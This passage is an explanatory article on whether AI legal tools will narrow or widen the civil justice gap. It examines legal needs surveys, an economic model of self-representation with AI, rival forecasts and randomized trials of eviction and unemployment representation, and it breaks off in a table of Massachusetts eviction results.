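# Will AI legal assistance narrow or widen the justice gap?

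## What is the justice gap, and how do surveys measure it?

The justice gap is the difference between the civil legal problems people have and the help they get to resolve them. Civil law covers disputes that involve no criminal charge, such as an eviction, a hospital bill sent to a debt collector, a benefit payment that stops without explanation, a divorce or unpaid wages. Most people with such problems never speak to a lawyer, and many could not afford one. Governments and charities have long tried to narrow the gap with legal aid, which is free or subsidised legal help for people who cannot afford a lawyer. In the last few years, AI systems have also begun to explain rights, draft court papers and suggest where to turn, at almost no cost to the user, and some legal aid organisations use similar tools to sort the people who ask them for help. These systems may reach people who had no help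 before, or they may replace scarce human lawyers and leave the poorest users to bear the risk of error. Which of these is happening depends partly on what the gap consists of, and researchers disagree about that more than is apparent from the headline figures. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and the United Kingdom.

### Problems without a right to a lawyer

In an eviction case, the landlord files a claim and the court sends the tenant a summons. The tenant must answer within a short time or appear on a given day. A tenant who does neither usually loses automatically, which is called a default judgment. Debt cases work the same way. A benefits dispute starts instead with a letter refusing payment, followed by a deadline for appeal and possibly a hearing. These steps are seldom hard for a landlord's or debt collector's lawyer, who takes them every week. A self-represented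 litigant, a party with no lawyer ("pro se" in American courts), is often taking them for the first time.

Few countries guarantee a lawyer to people who can't afford one in a civil case. Constitutions and courts have mostly tied that right to the threat of prison. In 1963 the US Supreme Court required states to provide counsel for poor defendants facing serious criminal charges. But in *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981) it declined to require counsel for every parent who stands to lose a child, and presumed a right only where someone may lose their physical liberty. The European Court of Human Rights went somewhat further in *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), holding that access to a civil court must be effective. That sometimes requires a lawyer, though a state may also meet the duty by simplifying its procedure. Governments therefore ration civil legal aid by income and type of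 case. More than half of the 2,096 American adults in Legal Services Corporation's *Harris Poll*, run in July 2024, wrongly believed that they had a right to a lawyer in civil cases.

### One survey, step by step

Most civil problems never reach a court, so court files cannot show the size of the gap. *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023* (Ames, Gallop and colleagues, 2024) found that only 5% of people with a legal problem in England and Wales had used a court or tribunal to deal with it. Researchers therefore rely on legal needs surveys, which ask a sample of people about everyday problems with a legal side, what they did about them and how the problems ended.

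The best-known result of this method is that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil problems. The figure comes from *The Justice Gap* (Slosar, 2022), a report for the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), the body through which the US Congress funds civil legal aid. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted the survey by telephone and online in autumn 2021. It covered 2,003 adults with household incomes at or below 125% of the federal poverty level and 3,305 with higher incomes.

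Respondents first marked which of 81 specific problems they or someone in their household had had in the past 12 months. Among the low-income households, 26% had difficulty with medical debt and 15% had fallen for a scam. Among those who rented, 26% had a landlord who did not maintain the property. Overall, 74% of the low-income households had at least one problem and 20% had ten or more. Surveys use lists like this because people seldom recognise a legal problem as one. For that reason, Ames and colleagues presented theirs as "everyday problems", and only 11% of the people who had one thought at first that it was legal.

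Respondents then rated how badly each problem they had personally experienced had affected their household, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "severely". LSC calls a problem substantial if the answer was "very much" or "severely", and 38% of low-income adults had at least one substantial problem. NORC then asked for details on up to ten problems per person, leaving out those with no effect.

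The question about action covered only whether the respondent had talked to a lawyer or other legal professional about the problem. Including cases where they had tried and failed to reach one, people had sought legal help for 25% of substantial problems.

The distinction between full representation, limited help and self-help matters for what AI might do. Full representation means a lawyer takes on the whole case, including negotiation and hearings. Limited help, also called unbundled services, covers one part of the work, such as a single consultation, form or hearing. Self-help is what people do alone with guides, websites or AI tools. Survey respondents wanted advice about their own situation for 59% of the problems they took to a lawyer, representation in court for 39% and help with forms for 35%, and they could name more than one kind of help. Much of this demand is therefore for limited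 help.

Finally, NORC asked respondents whether they had been able to get "as much legal help with this issue as you wanted". They said no for 66% of the substantial problems on which they had sought help.

The headline figure of 92% combines the 75% of substantial problems for which people sought no legal help with the roughly 17% (66% of the remaining 25%) for which they sought it and got too little. About four-fifths of the figure therefore consists of problems that nobody took to a lawyer, whether or not they wanted one. The calculation ignores how a problem ended, so a tenant whose broken heating affected her "very much" counts towards the 92% even if she got it fixed with one phone call to the landlord.

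LSC's own data give quite different gaps when the definition moves:

| What counts as the gap | Share |
|---|---|
| No legal help or not enough, all problems with any impact | 93% |
| No legal help or not enough, substantial problems only | 92% |
| Not enough help, among substantial problems where people sought it | 66% |
| People sought help and got too little, as a share of all substantial problems | about 17% |
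| No help or not enough, among eligible problems brought to LSC-funded legal aid | 71% |

The 17% is too low as a measure of need. Among people who went without legal help for at least one problem, 46% gave worry about the cost as a reason. For 74% of their problems, respondents either thought that no lawyer could help or did not know, and people who don't know that help exists have not really chosen to go without it. The 92% is too high because it includes everyone who managed well. The level of need lies somewhere between the two figures, but the survey does not show where.

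It does show a difference by income, mainly for substantial problems. Americans at or above four times the poverty level get no legal help, or not enough, for 93% of problems with lesser impact, about the same as the 94% for poor people. For substantial problems, the figures are 78% for the better-off and 92% for the poor. Part of this difference arises because better-off people ask for help more often (for 32% of substantial problems, against 25%), but more of it arises after they ask. By the same calculation as before, they got less help than they wanted in about three in ten requests, against two in three among the poor. The better-off sample contained only 320 substantial problems, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

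Five years earlier, LSC had put the gap at 86%, and Legal Services Corporation's *Justice Gap Research* still lists that figure beside the newer one. The two figures are not comparable enough to show a trend. The 86% covers problems of any severity, for which the later equivalent is 93%. The surveys also differ in the problems they list (88, then 81), in some of the wording and in how they chose problems for follow-up. Legal Services Corporation's *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* cautions against comparing precise estimates for these reasons. LSC has not repeated the survey since, and Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*, a budget request that gives the income limits for 2026, still uses the 92%.

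### Other countries, other definitions

Two large surveys of England and Wales in 2023 produced results that are hard to reconcile. Ames and colleagues, working for the Ministry of Justice, found in 10,324 interviews that 50% of adults had had at least one legal problem in the previous 18 months. The Legal Services Board's *Online survey of individuals’ handling of legal issues in England and Wales 2023* covered 34 issues and had 17,668 online and 500 offline responses. Duncan's summary of that survey, *Only half of public receive professional help for legal issues, report finds*, reports that 66% of people had had a legal issue within four years; 52% received professional help, 11% had help from friends, family or other non-professionals, and 38% had none. In the ministry's survey, only 37% got any professional advice, and 9% got it from a solicitor, barrister, law centre or the state's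 Civil Legal Advice service.

The longer period explains some of the difference between them, but the choice of issues probably explains more. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers, ran its survey with the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body. Their list of issues includes wills, probate and house purchases, for which people usually hire a professional. The ministry counted probate and divorce separately. Legal Action Group's *Legal needs unpacking the latest research* criticised an earlier edition of the Board's survey for this emphasis on transactional services, and noted that an online survey may undercount problems, such as repossessions, among people who are not online.

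A survey in the Australian state of Victoria uses another definition of need. Victoria Law Foundation's *The Public Understanding of Law Survey (PULS)* describes a sample of 6,008 people, most of them interviewed face to face. Just over 20% of their problems reached a legal service, and Victoria Law Foundation's *PULS Volume 1 is now available* reports that 78% of people with legal need had that need unmet. The 78% is a share of people with a legal need, not of all problems. Under a 2019 guide to such surveys by the OECD and the Open Society Foundations, a legal need exists only when someone cannot deal with a problem properly without support, and it is unmet if they don't get that support. By that standard, the tenant who fixed her heating with a phone call has no unmet need. More recently, the state's legal regulator piloted new questions about what kind of help people look for and whether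 they get it, as reported in VLSB+C's *New Vision for a New Future* (2025).

New Zealand's 2023 survey of more than 5,000 people covered only major problems and found that a third of adults had had one in the past year, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Legal Needs Survey highlights gaps in access and support*. California's latest results are harder to interpret. The State Bar of California surveyed more than 6,000 residents for its 2024 study, a follow-up to one from 2019. Law360's *More Californians Face Legal Issues, But Get Less Help* reports that the share of problems for which Californians sought legal help fell from 32% to 18% between the two studies. Daily Journal's *Justice gap widens as fewer Californians find legal help* (2025) reports that problems were about equally common at every income, affecting 72% to 75% of households in each group.

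The 2019 California survey found that people got no help or inadequate help for 85% of problems. The State Bar of California's *California’s largest legal aid funder reports $628 million* attributes the same percentage to the 2024 study, but describes it as the share of problems that "go unresolved because people cannot find or afford legal help". Surveys of this type do not support that much stronger claim, because many problems end without a lawyer and people skip lawyers for reasons other than price.

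The largest number in circulation, 5.1 billion people or about two-thirds of humanity, is a broader measure still. It is an estimate by the World Justice Project, a Washington research organisation, of how many people have at least one unmet justice need, according to New Zealand Law Society's *Two-thirds of global population estimated to have access to justice issues*. World Justice Project's *Measuring the Justice Gap* adds together people who cannot obtain justice for everyday problems, people excluded from the opportunities the law provides, and people living in extreme conditions of injustice. The estimate grew out of an audit of more than 600 potential data sources, according to Law360's *5.1B People Lack Access to Justice, Landmark Report Finds*, so it is a synthesis and not the result of one survey. World Justice Project's *The Global Justice Gap* counts 1.4 billion people with unmet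 civil or administrative needs, the part of the total that corresponds to the American and British figures. The World Justice Project has since broken this part down for 104 countries.

### People who do nothing, and what they lack

Like "unmet need", "did nothing" can be defined broadly or narrowly. In the English and Welsh survey, 8% of people with a problem took no action, but 24% sought no information or advice from anyone, and a further 5% looked for advice and failed to get it. For half of the people with a problem, the most formal step was self-help, which includes reading a website, asking a relative or arguing with the other side. The typical person who doesn't see a lawyer therefore does something about the problem, but without expert help. These people are the most likely users of an AI system.

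People gave different reasons for not going to court. Among those who had never considered it, 35% saw no need to and 28% thought the matter too trivial. Among those who had considered it and decided against it, 29% cited the cost of a lawyer, 28% stress and 25% court fees. Cost deterred 30% from using a solicitor or barrister, rising to 49% in the poorest households.

Researchers use the term "legal capability" for the knowledge, skills, confidence and resources a person needs to deal with a legal problem. Legal capability is unequally spread and clearly linked to disadvantage, according to the Judicial College of Victoria's *New VLF report reveals insights into legal capability in Victoria*. *The Public Understanding of Law Survey (PULS) Volume 3* (Balmer, Pleasence and colleagues, 2024) analyses how it relates to what people do about a problem and whether they get the help they need.

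Income affects some parts of capability more than others. In the LSC survey, rich and poor Americans were about equally ignorant of what lawyers do. In every income group, people thought that a lawyer could not help with 44% to 47% of their problems. But poor Americans were less confident about getting help. Only 45% were at least somewhat confident that they could find a lawyer they could afford for something serious, compared with 73% of better-off Americans, and 39% agreed that people like them could use the civil legal system to enforce their rights, compared with 59%. If this pattern is general, a tool that only supplies information will help with the lack of knowledge common to all income groups but will not reduce the gap in confidence between them.

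In the English and Welsh data, about 9% of people who had not considered going to court did not know that it was possible, and they disproportionately had less education, weaker digital skills or poorer English. Low-income American adults are more than twice as likely as adults in general to have left school without a diploma (20% against 9%), so they probably face the same barrier.

People with long-term health conditions were slightly more likely than others to use a formal process such as a court or mediation (14% against 10%), and people on means-tested benefits were more likely to get legal or professional help than people on no benefits (32% against 21%). These groups do seek help, but they have more problems to deal with: 73% of people on means-tested benefits had had a legal problem, as had 72% of people with a mental health condition lasting over a year, against 44% of those with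 no health condition. People with a long-term illness or disability were also more likely to suffer harm from their problem, such as stress or lost confidence (58% against 42% of others).

### How much legal aid there is

About 50 million Americans live below 125% of the poverty threshold. LSC funds 132 organisations with 877 offices to serve them, or one office for every 57,000 poor people. This ratio indicates only the order of magnitude of how scarce legal aid lawyers are, because one office may have two lawyers and another fifty, and some legal aid in the United States has other funders.

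Intake records confirm this. For four weeks in October 2021, LSC's grantees recorded every eligible request, from which Slosar estimates 1.9 million problems a year, or more than 2,000 per office. The grantees turned away 49% for lack of resources, and had the means to fully resolve only 56% of the problems they did help with. That leaves 1.4 million problems a year, or 71%, with no help or too little. These requests are only a fraction of the total need. If 38% of low-income adults have a substantial problem in a year, that is about 13 million people. Any organisation in this position has to practise triage, which means sorting applicants by problem, urgency and eligibility and deciding how much help each one gets. It also depends on referral, which means sending people to another service that is meant to help them.

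Geography makes the shortage worse. California has nearly 200,000 active lawyers, yet 16 of its 58 counties were "legal deserts" in 2025, and its rural areas have 12% of the population and 3% of the lawyers, according to the State Bar of California's *State Bar report finds funding cuts would severely weaken legal aid lifeline*. The legal information company LexisNexis (2026) calculated that 14.49 million people in England and Wales, 23.4% of the population, live where the need for legal aid is high and access to it is limited. The district of South Norfolk was a desert in all five areas of law the company examined.

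### Too few lawyers, or too few fair outcomes?

In her 2019 essay *Access to What?*, Rebecca Sandefur, an American sociologist who co-wrote the Victorian study of capability, argued that people lack just resolutions to their problems, rather than legal services. A lawyer is one way to reach a just resolution, she argued, but often not a necessary one. Such numbers naturally suggest a shortage of services, as does LSC's definition, which compares people's needs with the resources available to meet them. On that view, the remedy is more lawyers, more money for legal aid or cheaper substitutes for both.

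The surveys give her view considerable support. Americans with money get no legal help, or not enough, for most of their serious problems, and a shortage is unlikely to explain all of these cases. Getting help also doesn't always solve the problem. In England and Wales, 51% of people who had used a legal or professional adviser said the adviser had resolved or reduced the problem, 34% said the help had made no difference, and 3% said it had made things worse.

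But the same data limit this argument. When more is at stake, better-off Americans get much more legal help but poor Americans get barely any more, which suggests that poor people would use lawyers too if they could. A problem can also end badly without the person knowing. In the English and Welsh survey, 64% of problems had "concluded", but that includes the 17% that persisted after the person had given up. Among the other concluded problems, some people surely settled for less than the law would have given them. It would be better to measure whether problems were resolved fairly, but this is much harder, because respondents can tell whether a dispute is over far more easily than whether it ended fairly.

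The two views imply different tests for AI. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about her rights, sends her landlord a letter and gets her repairs. LSC would still count her in the gap because she has not talked to a lawyer or other legal professional, so millions of successes like hers would not lower the 92% figure. Now suppose a legal aid office uses AI to give brief advice to twice as many callers, and all of them say they got as much help as they wanted. The measured gap shrinks, even if they are all later evicted. On Sandefur's view, we can't tell whether AI helped in either situation without following the cases to their end to see whether tenants kept homes they were entitled to keep, or debtors escaped debts they did not owe.

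## How could cheaper legal help narrow or widen the gap?

Cheaper legal help may benefit people who would otherwise have dropped their case, even if the help is mediocre. But the same help may leave people worse off if they use it to represent themselves when they would otherwise have had a lawyer. Court records list both groups as self-represented litigants, so a rise in self-representation does not by itself show whether the justice gap is narrowing.

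### Hire a lawyer, represent yourself or drop the matter

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) includes a small economic model of who enters and who switches. The authors work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI. Most of the paper concerns law firms and business clients, but the model begins with an individual who has a legal problem and can hire a lawyer, represent herself or drop the matter. She chooses the option with the highest expected payoff.

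| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $v$ | What the claim is worth to her if she wins |
| $p_c$ | The price of a lawyer |
| $\pi_L$ | The chance of winning with a lawyer |
| $\pi_S$ | The chance of winning alone, above zero but lower than $\pi_L$ |
| $d$ | The effort of preparing the case herself, expressed in money |
| $a$ | The share of that effort that AI removes, from 0 to 1 |

The expected payoff is $\pi_L v - p_c$ from hiring a lawyer, $\pi_S v - (1-a)d$ from self-representation, and zero from dropping the matter.

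Self-representation is better than dropping the matter when $\pi_S v \ge (1-a)d$, which sets a minimum value for the claim. It is better than hiring a lawyer when $\pi_S v - (1-a)d \ge \pi_L v - p_c$. Collecting the terms in $v$ gives $(\pi_L - \pi_S)v \le p_c - (1-a)d$, which sets a maximum. Self-representation is therefore the best choice for claims in this range:

$$\frac{(1-a)d}{\pi_S} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \frac{p_c-(1-a)d}{\pi_L-\pi_S}$$

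People use AI to pursue a claim without a lawyer when the claim's value falls within a certain range. Claims below the range aren't worth the effort, and claims above it are large enough that a lawyer's better odds justify the fee. As AI removes more of the effort, the range widens at both ends. This adds entrants, who would otherwise not have pursued their smaller claims, and switchers, who would otherwise have hired a lawyer for their larger ones.

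### An illustrative example

As an invented example, suppose that a lawyer costs 3,000 and wins 80% of the time, while people who represent themselves win 40% of the time and spend effort worth 1,000. Self-representation then gives the best expected return on claims worth 2,500–5,000. If AI cuts the value of that effort to 400, the range widens to 1,000–6,500. Real win rates vary widely with the type of case and the level of help.

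| Value of the claim | Best choice without AI | Best choice with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | Drop it | Drop it |
| 1,000 to 2,500 | Drop it | Self-represent (entrants) |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | Self-represent | Self-represent, with 600 less effort |
| 5,000 to 6,500 | Hire a lawyer | Self-represent (switchers) |
| Above 6,500 | Hire a lawyer | Hire a lawyer |

Someone with a claim of 2,000 used to drop it, because she could expect to win only 800 and pursuing it took effort worth 1,000. With AI, she can expect to gain 400.

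A switcher with a claim of 6,000 used to hire a lawyer, for an expected gain of 1,800 (80% of 6,000, less the fee). She now represents herself with AI, for an expected gain of 2,000. She is 200 better off on average, but her chance of winning has halved, from 80% to 40%. The switch pays only if her true chance of winning without a lawyer is at least 37%, which leaves little room for error. If she believes it is 40% but it is really 20%, her expected gain is 800, which is 1,000 less than with a lawyer.

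Entrants lose less from the same mistake because they had no lawyer to give up. If their true chance of winning is 20%, then on average entrants with a claim of 2,000 break even and those with the smallest claim lose 200.

Legal aid clients, by contrast, pay nothing for a lawyer. A client with a claim of 6,000 can expect 4,800 with a lawyer, so she would not switch to self-help however cheap it became. If the legal aid office moves her to an AI tool, her expected gain falls to 2,000. The tool works as well for her as for the paying client who switches, but she saves no fee. Whether the office does harm overall depends on what the lawyer does next. If the lawyer takes on another person with an identical claim who would otherwise have used AI, that person gains the 2,800 that the first client lost. The combined gain rises only if the office moves clients for whom a lawyer adds little. If a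 funder cuts the lawyer's post instead, no other client's gain offsets the first client's loss.

Self-represented filings in US federal courts have risen since 2022. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) find that the pattern suggests people are bringing cases they would not otherwise have brought. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that their data can show that AI caused the rise.

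### What the model leaves out

The model contains no budget limit. A tenant with no savings can't spend $3,000 on a lawyer, however good an investment it would be, so she must choose between representing herself and giving up. Cheaper self-help can't make her a switcher. Switchers must be people who could pay for a lawyer or had free help, and most poor Americans with a serious civil problem have neither the money nor the help. For this reason, Arbel (2025) argues in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that AI's faults should be measured against the realistic alternatives, which for poor people are often self-help or nothing. That is a good argument about entrants, but it doesn't apply to a client whom legal aid would have represented.

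Zhang and colleagues also hold the chances of winning fixed to isolate the effect of cheaper drafting. In the example, those chances matter more than the drafting cost. Bibas (2025), a US federal appeals judge, writes in *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI* that lawyers seem to matter in formal, adversarial courts but may add little in informal ones. Suppose a simpler procedure raised the chance of winning alone from 40% to 70%, without AI. The person with a claim of 6,000 could then expect 3,200 by representing herself, compared with the 2,000 she gets from AI under the old procedure. Most of the disagreement about AI is about whether it also raises the chance of winning or only makes it easier to file.

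#### Defendants

The model describes someone with a claim to pursue, who loses nothing more by dropping it. If a debt collector wrongly sues someone for 6,000 and she does not respond, the default judgment costs her the 6,000 and perhaps court fees. The algebra can be adapted by letting $v$ stand for the loss she avoids by responding, but the effort of drafting explains her failure to respond less well than it explains a claimant's decision to drop a claim.

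More than 70% of defendants in American debt cases lose by default, even though many of the suits lack merit and responding is not complicated, according to *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). New York offers a form on which defendants only tick boxes, but one question is whether they wish to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay, and few people without legal training would know the word. Zhang and colleagues accept that their mechanism is weaker where the paperwork is short. It therefore fits debt cases poorly, although these are among the cases in which people most often need help. An AI tool that explained the form, or persuaded defendants to return it, could help them a great deal even if it saved them little drafting.

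#### People who misjudge their chances

The model assumes that people know what their claim is worth and how likely they are to win. But legal help is what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers struggle to judge its quality even after using it. Someone who loses with an AI-drafted complaint may never learn whether the draft was bad or the case was hopeless. This makes it easy to repeat the costly mistake in the example, where a switcher believes the chance of winning is 40% when it is really 20%.

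People also err in the other direction, by overlooking claims they could make. Sociologists describe a dispute as passing through three steps: a person sees that she has suffered a harm, holds someone responsible for it and demands a remedy. Most potential claims are dropped at these early steps, and poorer people drop more of theirs. Arbel tested how AI might help by telling ChatGPT that a landlord wanted the tenant to pay for mould in the basement. ChatGPT gave the generic answer that landlords are normally responsible for keeping a home habitable, but this took the tenant through all three steps at once. Arbel concedes that one query proves little. If the effect is common, however, AI will produce entrants the model doesn't account for, because they had never put any value on their claims.

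#### Opponents with AI

Winning a dispute often depends on having a better case than the other side. Curl and colleagues distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as motions and briefs, from the outcomes that clients want. If both sides can produce more outputs, neither necessarily gets a better outcome. In the example, a person represents herself on a claim of 4,000, and using AI raises her expected gain from 600 to 1,200. If her opponent's AI then reduces her chance of winning from 40% to 25%, her expected gain falls back to 600. If her chance drops below 25%, she is worse off than if neither side had AI.

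Curl and colleagues give the historical example of discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when the parties hand over relevant documents. Search software could have made discovery cheaper, but lawyers used the growing number of digital files to impose work on each other. In cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, average litigation costs at Fortune 200 companies rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence can't establish what digitisation caused. Eviction and small debt cases also probably leave less room for escalation than corporate lawsuits.

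Opponents may also respond by settling. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that people who face higher legal costs than their opponents accept worse settlements, and that cheap early advice from AI could reduce this disadvantage. In the model, a landlord can ignore a claim for 2,000 from a tenant without AI, because suing would cost her more than she could expect to win. With AI, suing is worthwhile, so the landlord has a reason to pay before she files. Court records would not show that gain for the tenant. When the claimant has the cheaper tools, they can hurt poor defendants by making small claims worth pursuing. Arbel notes that the cost of filing now deters professional debt buyers from suing over amounts below $500.

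### Rival forecasts

Bibas expects poor and middle-class people to receive most of the benefit, largely at the expense of lawyers. He thinks AI is probably already better at legal work than most people who represent themselves, and that some help is better than none. He compares the change to the arrival of Uber, which took customers from taxis but seems to have increased the total number of rides. In the terms used here, he expects many entrants and finds the switching acceptable. His forecast depends on courts simplifying their procedures and on regulators loosening the rules on who may give legal help. He would keep human lawyers closely involved in serious criminal cases, and perhaps in divorce and child custody.

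Arbel agrees that AI will bring many more people to court, but doubts that the courts will let them keep the gains. Curl and colleagues report his rough estimate that litigation will rise two- to fivefold. Judges have limited time, and Arbel argues that they and legislatures have often responded to past surges by narrowing rights or tightening procedure. They might, for instance, demand more evidence or dismiss more claims as too small to matter. The law would then offer less to the people who finally got into court. The barriers that AI removes also stop some abusive and baseless claims, so Arbel does not predict the net effect. He proposes that courts adopt AI themselves so they can handle more cases.

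Curl and colleagues put more weight on the obstacles that come before court. American states prohibit people without a licence from practising law, and it is unclear when an AI tool that applies the law to someone's situation breaks that rule. Upsolve, a non-profit, trained volunteers to help people with New York's debt form and sued to protect the work. It won an injunction, which an appeals court overturned. An organisation offering an AI tool for the same purpose would run a similar risk. Curl and colleagues also expect slower or less careful decisions if filings increase faster than judges can handle them. They argue that AI won't make legal outcomes cheaper without reform.

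These forecasts concern the total amount of help or justice. Simshaw's *Access to A.I. Justice* (2022) focuses more on who gets which kind, and describes three ways AI could leave the legal system with one tier for the rich and another for the poor.

In one scenario, people with money keep human lawyers and everyone else gets inferior software. Legal aid offices might cause this by sending some applicants to a lawyer and the rest to software. Funders might also cause it if they decided the software was good enough and stopped paying for full representation. The software might be only better than nothing, and it could harm users in ways they can't detect. This lower tier would include both the legal aid client whose expected gain fell from 4,800 to 2,000 and the entrant who gained 400, so whether it widens the gap depends on what help its members would otherwise have had.

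In another scenario, AI is excellent but expensive. Large firms combine it with skilled lawyers, whom Simshaw calls "cyborg" lawyers, while small firms and their clients fall behind. This now looks less likely than it did in 2022, since anyone can use a capable chatbot at little or no cost. Zhang and colleagues find that law firms with lower revenue per lawyer report more use of AI, but the study compares large commercial firms, not the small practices that ordinary people use. Rich clients may still gain more, because the same tool is more valuable to someone whose lawyer can check its output.

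In Simshaw's remaining scenario, little changes. The technology might work less well than expected, lawyers might resist it, or cost might not be the main reason people go without help. The surveys give some support to the last possibility, since low-income Americans often do not know that a lawyer could help with their problem. A lower price does nothing for people who aren't looking for help, unless they mention the problem to a chatbot for some other reason, as in Arbel's mould example.

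### Three tests of narrowing

Both sides of this debate can be right if they mean different things by "narrowing the gap." *Distributing Civil Justice* argues that whether a policy promotes access to justice depends on what people are supposed to gain access to. Three tests cover most of the disagreement among forecasts.

The easiest test to pass is whether more people get advice, drafting or representation, from a person or from AI. Entrants count towards it because they would otherwise have gone without help, but switchers don't because they exchange one kind of help for another.

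A stricter test is whether more problems end with what the law entitles people to, without taking more time or money than people can bear. Using the same invented numbers as before, take 100 entrants with claims of 2,000 and 100 switchers with claims of 6,000. The entrants win 40 cases that nobody would have brought, and the switchers win 40 instead of 80. Total wins stay the same and the total awarded falls by 160,000, yet both groups are better off on average once fees and effort are counted. If the true chance of winning alone is 20% rather than 40%, total wins fall from 80 to 40.

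Success rates alone can therefore mislead. Cohen-Sasson (2026) points out in *The New Pro Se* that if more people file and the win rate stays the same, more people win, even though AI has improved nobody's odds. A falling win rate is also ambiguous, because the new filers may bring harder cases than the people who were already in court. To apply this test properly, researchers must compare people's outcomes with what would have happened without AI, including for those who would never have filed. Winning or losing also does not always show whether a result was just.

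The last test is whether the difference between poor and rich people's rates of just outcomes shrinks. Sandefur describes access to justice as restricted, because only some people and problems get a lawful resolution, and unequal, because wealthy people get one more often. Taylor Poppe, in *Institutional Design for Access to Justice*, reports a growing view that access means an equal ability to reach a just resolution, whether or not anyone goes to court. AI could pass the first two tests but fail this one. If just outcomes rose from 30% to 40% of poor people's problems and from 60% to 75% of rich people's, both groups would gain, but the difference would grow from 30 to 35 percentage points.

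AI could also narrow the gap in results between better-off and poor people by making better-off people do worse. If they gave up their lawyers, trusted a chatbot too much and lost more often, their results would move closer to those of the poor. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if poor people's results have not got worse and the gap has not shrunk simply because other people's results fell.

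## How much better do people fare with a lawyer than with limited legal help?

In the invented example, a client who gave up her lawyer for an AI tool halved her chance of winning. In trials with real clients, the loss from having only limited help ranged from nothing to nearly that much. In one Massachusetts court, an offer of full representation cut the share of tenants who lost their homes from 62% to 34%, while in another it made no visible difference. Both trials compared full representation with limited help. Most other studies compare it with almost no help, so they probably overstate how much more a lawyer helps than a short consultation would. Nearly all of this evidence is American, and much of it concerns evictions.

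### Why simple comparisons mislead

Dozens of studies have tried to measure a lawyer's effect by using court files to compare people who had a lawyer with people who didn't. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reviewed the results and found almost none of them trustworthy, though it adds that an untrustworthy result may still be right.

The main problem is selection bias. People with lawyers differ from people without them in ways that affect the result whatever the lawyer does. A tenant who phones legal aid, finds her lease and turns up for an interview would probably have done better than average without a lawyer. Lawyers also choose their clients, so an office that takes only strong cases will seem more effective than it is, while one that takes the most desperate cases may seem less effective. Judges add to the problem if they find lawyers for people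 whose cases already look good. Researchers can adjust for facts in the case files, such as the rent owed, but not for determination or the quality of the evidence, which aren't in the files.

Timing can also distort the comparison. Suppose a tenant loses by default in the second week, before she has found a lawyer. The files list her as having lost without one, though she might have hired a lawyer in the third week if the case had lasted that long.

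Random assignment removes these differences. Legal aid offices turn away many eligible people anyway, so a researcher can ask an office to screen applicants as usual and then draw lots to decide who gets an offer. The two groups will contain about the same share of determined tenants and strong cases. If their results differ by more than chance would produce, the offer caused the difference. Greiner and Pattanayak knew of only two earlier American trials of this kind.

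### Unemployment appeals

Their own trial took place at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where supervised law students represent poor clients. It covered disputes over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts, where an administrative law judge hears the case afresh. An offer of help from the bureau had no statistically significant effect on whether claimants won, but it delayed the decision by about two weeks.

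The state had wrongly refused benefits to roughly a third of the bureau's clients, who would eventually win. The delay probably left them without benefits for two more weeks. Greiner and Pattanayak conclude that the offer may have left the bureau's clients worse off in purely financial terms. The data rule out only a large effect of the offer on winning, and they don't show whether actually having a lawyer made people more likely to win.

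Greiner and Pattanayak describe the students' work as good, so the result may have other causes. The bureau may have attracted people who could manage alone, the hearings may have been easy to handle without a lawyer, or the legal questions may have been simple. The result fits Bibas's view that lawyers add little in informal settings. If he is right, people with such cases would lose little by using something cheaper than a lawyer.

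### Two eviction trials in Massachusetts

The evidence on evictions is more complicated. A Boston Bar Association task force raised money for two pilots that offered tenants a lawyer, one mostly in a specialised Housing Court and the other in a general District Court. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports the Housing Court trial in detail and compares its results with those from the District Court.

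The Housing Court trial covered 184 people facing eviction, nearly all of them tenants. Each first attended either a 60-to-90-minute clinic on eviction law or a meeting with a legal aid lawyer. At the clinic, people whose landlords had already sued got help with two forms: the answer, which sets out the tenant's defences, and a discovery request, which automatically postpones the trial by two weeks.

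Greiner and colleagues then randomly split the tenants into two groups. The legal aid office offered 85 people full representation and told the other 99 that they could use its "lawyer for the day" if their case reached court. This lawyer typically spent 10 to 25 minutes learning about the case in the hallway, then helped the tenant negotiate with the landlord and took part in mediation. The lawyer did not file motions or speak before the judge. Lawyers spent an average of 12.4 hours per case in the group offered full representation, compared with an estimated 1.7 hours in the other group.

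In the District Court trial, a different legal aid office ran two- to three-hour clinics, where it helped tenants with the same forms. It then offered full representation to 76 tenants but not to another 53. There was no lawyer-for-the-day program, so 96% of the second group had no legal help beyond the clinic.

| | Housing Court: offer of full representation | Housing Court: limited help | District Court: offer of full representation | District Court: limited help |
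|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 85 | 99 | 76 | 53 |
| Lost their home | 67% | 66% | 34% | 62% |
| Rent saved, in months | 1.8 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Demanded a jury trial | 18% | 9% | 81% | 74% |
| Tenant's motions before judgment, per case | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.81 |

"Rent saved" is how much better off tenants ended up than if they had paid what their landlords said they owed. Individual cases varied enormously, and a few very large results helped raise the average to 9.4 months. The difference in lost homes is easier to interpret. The District Court programme saved about one more home for every four offers.

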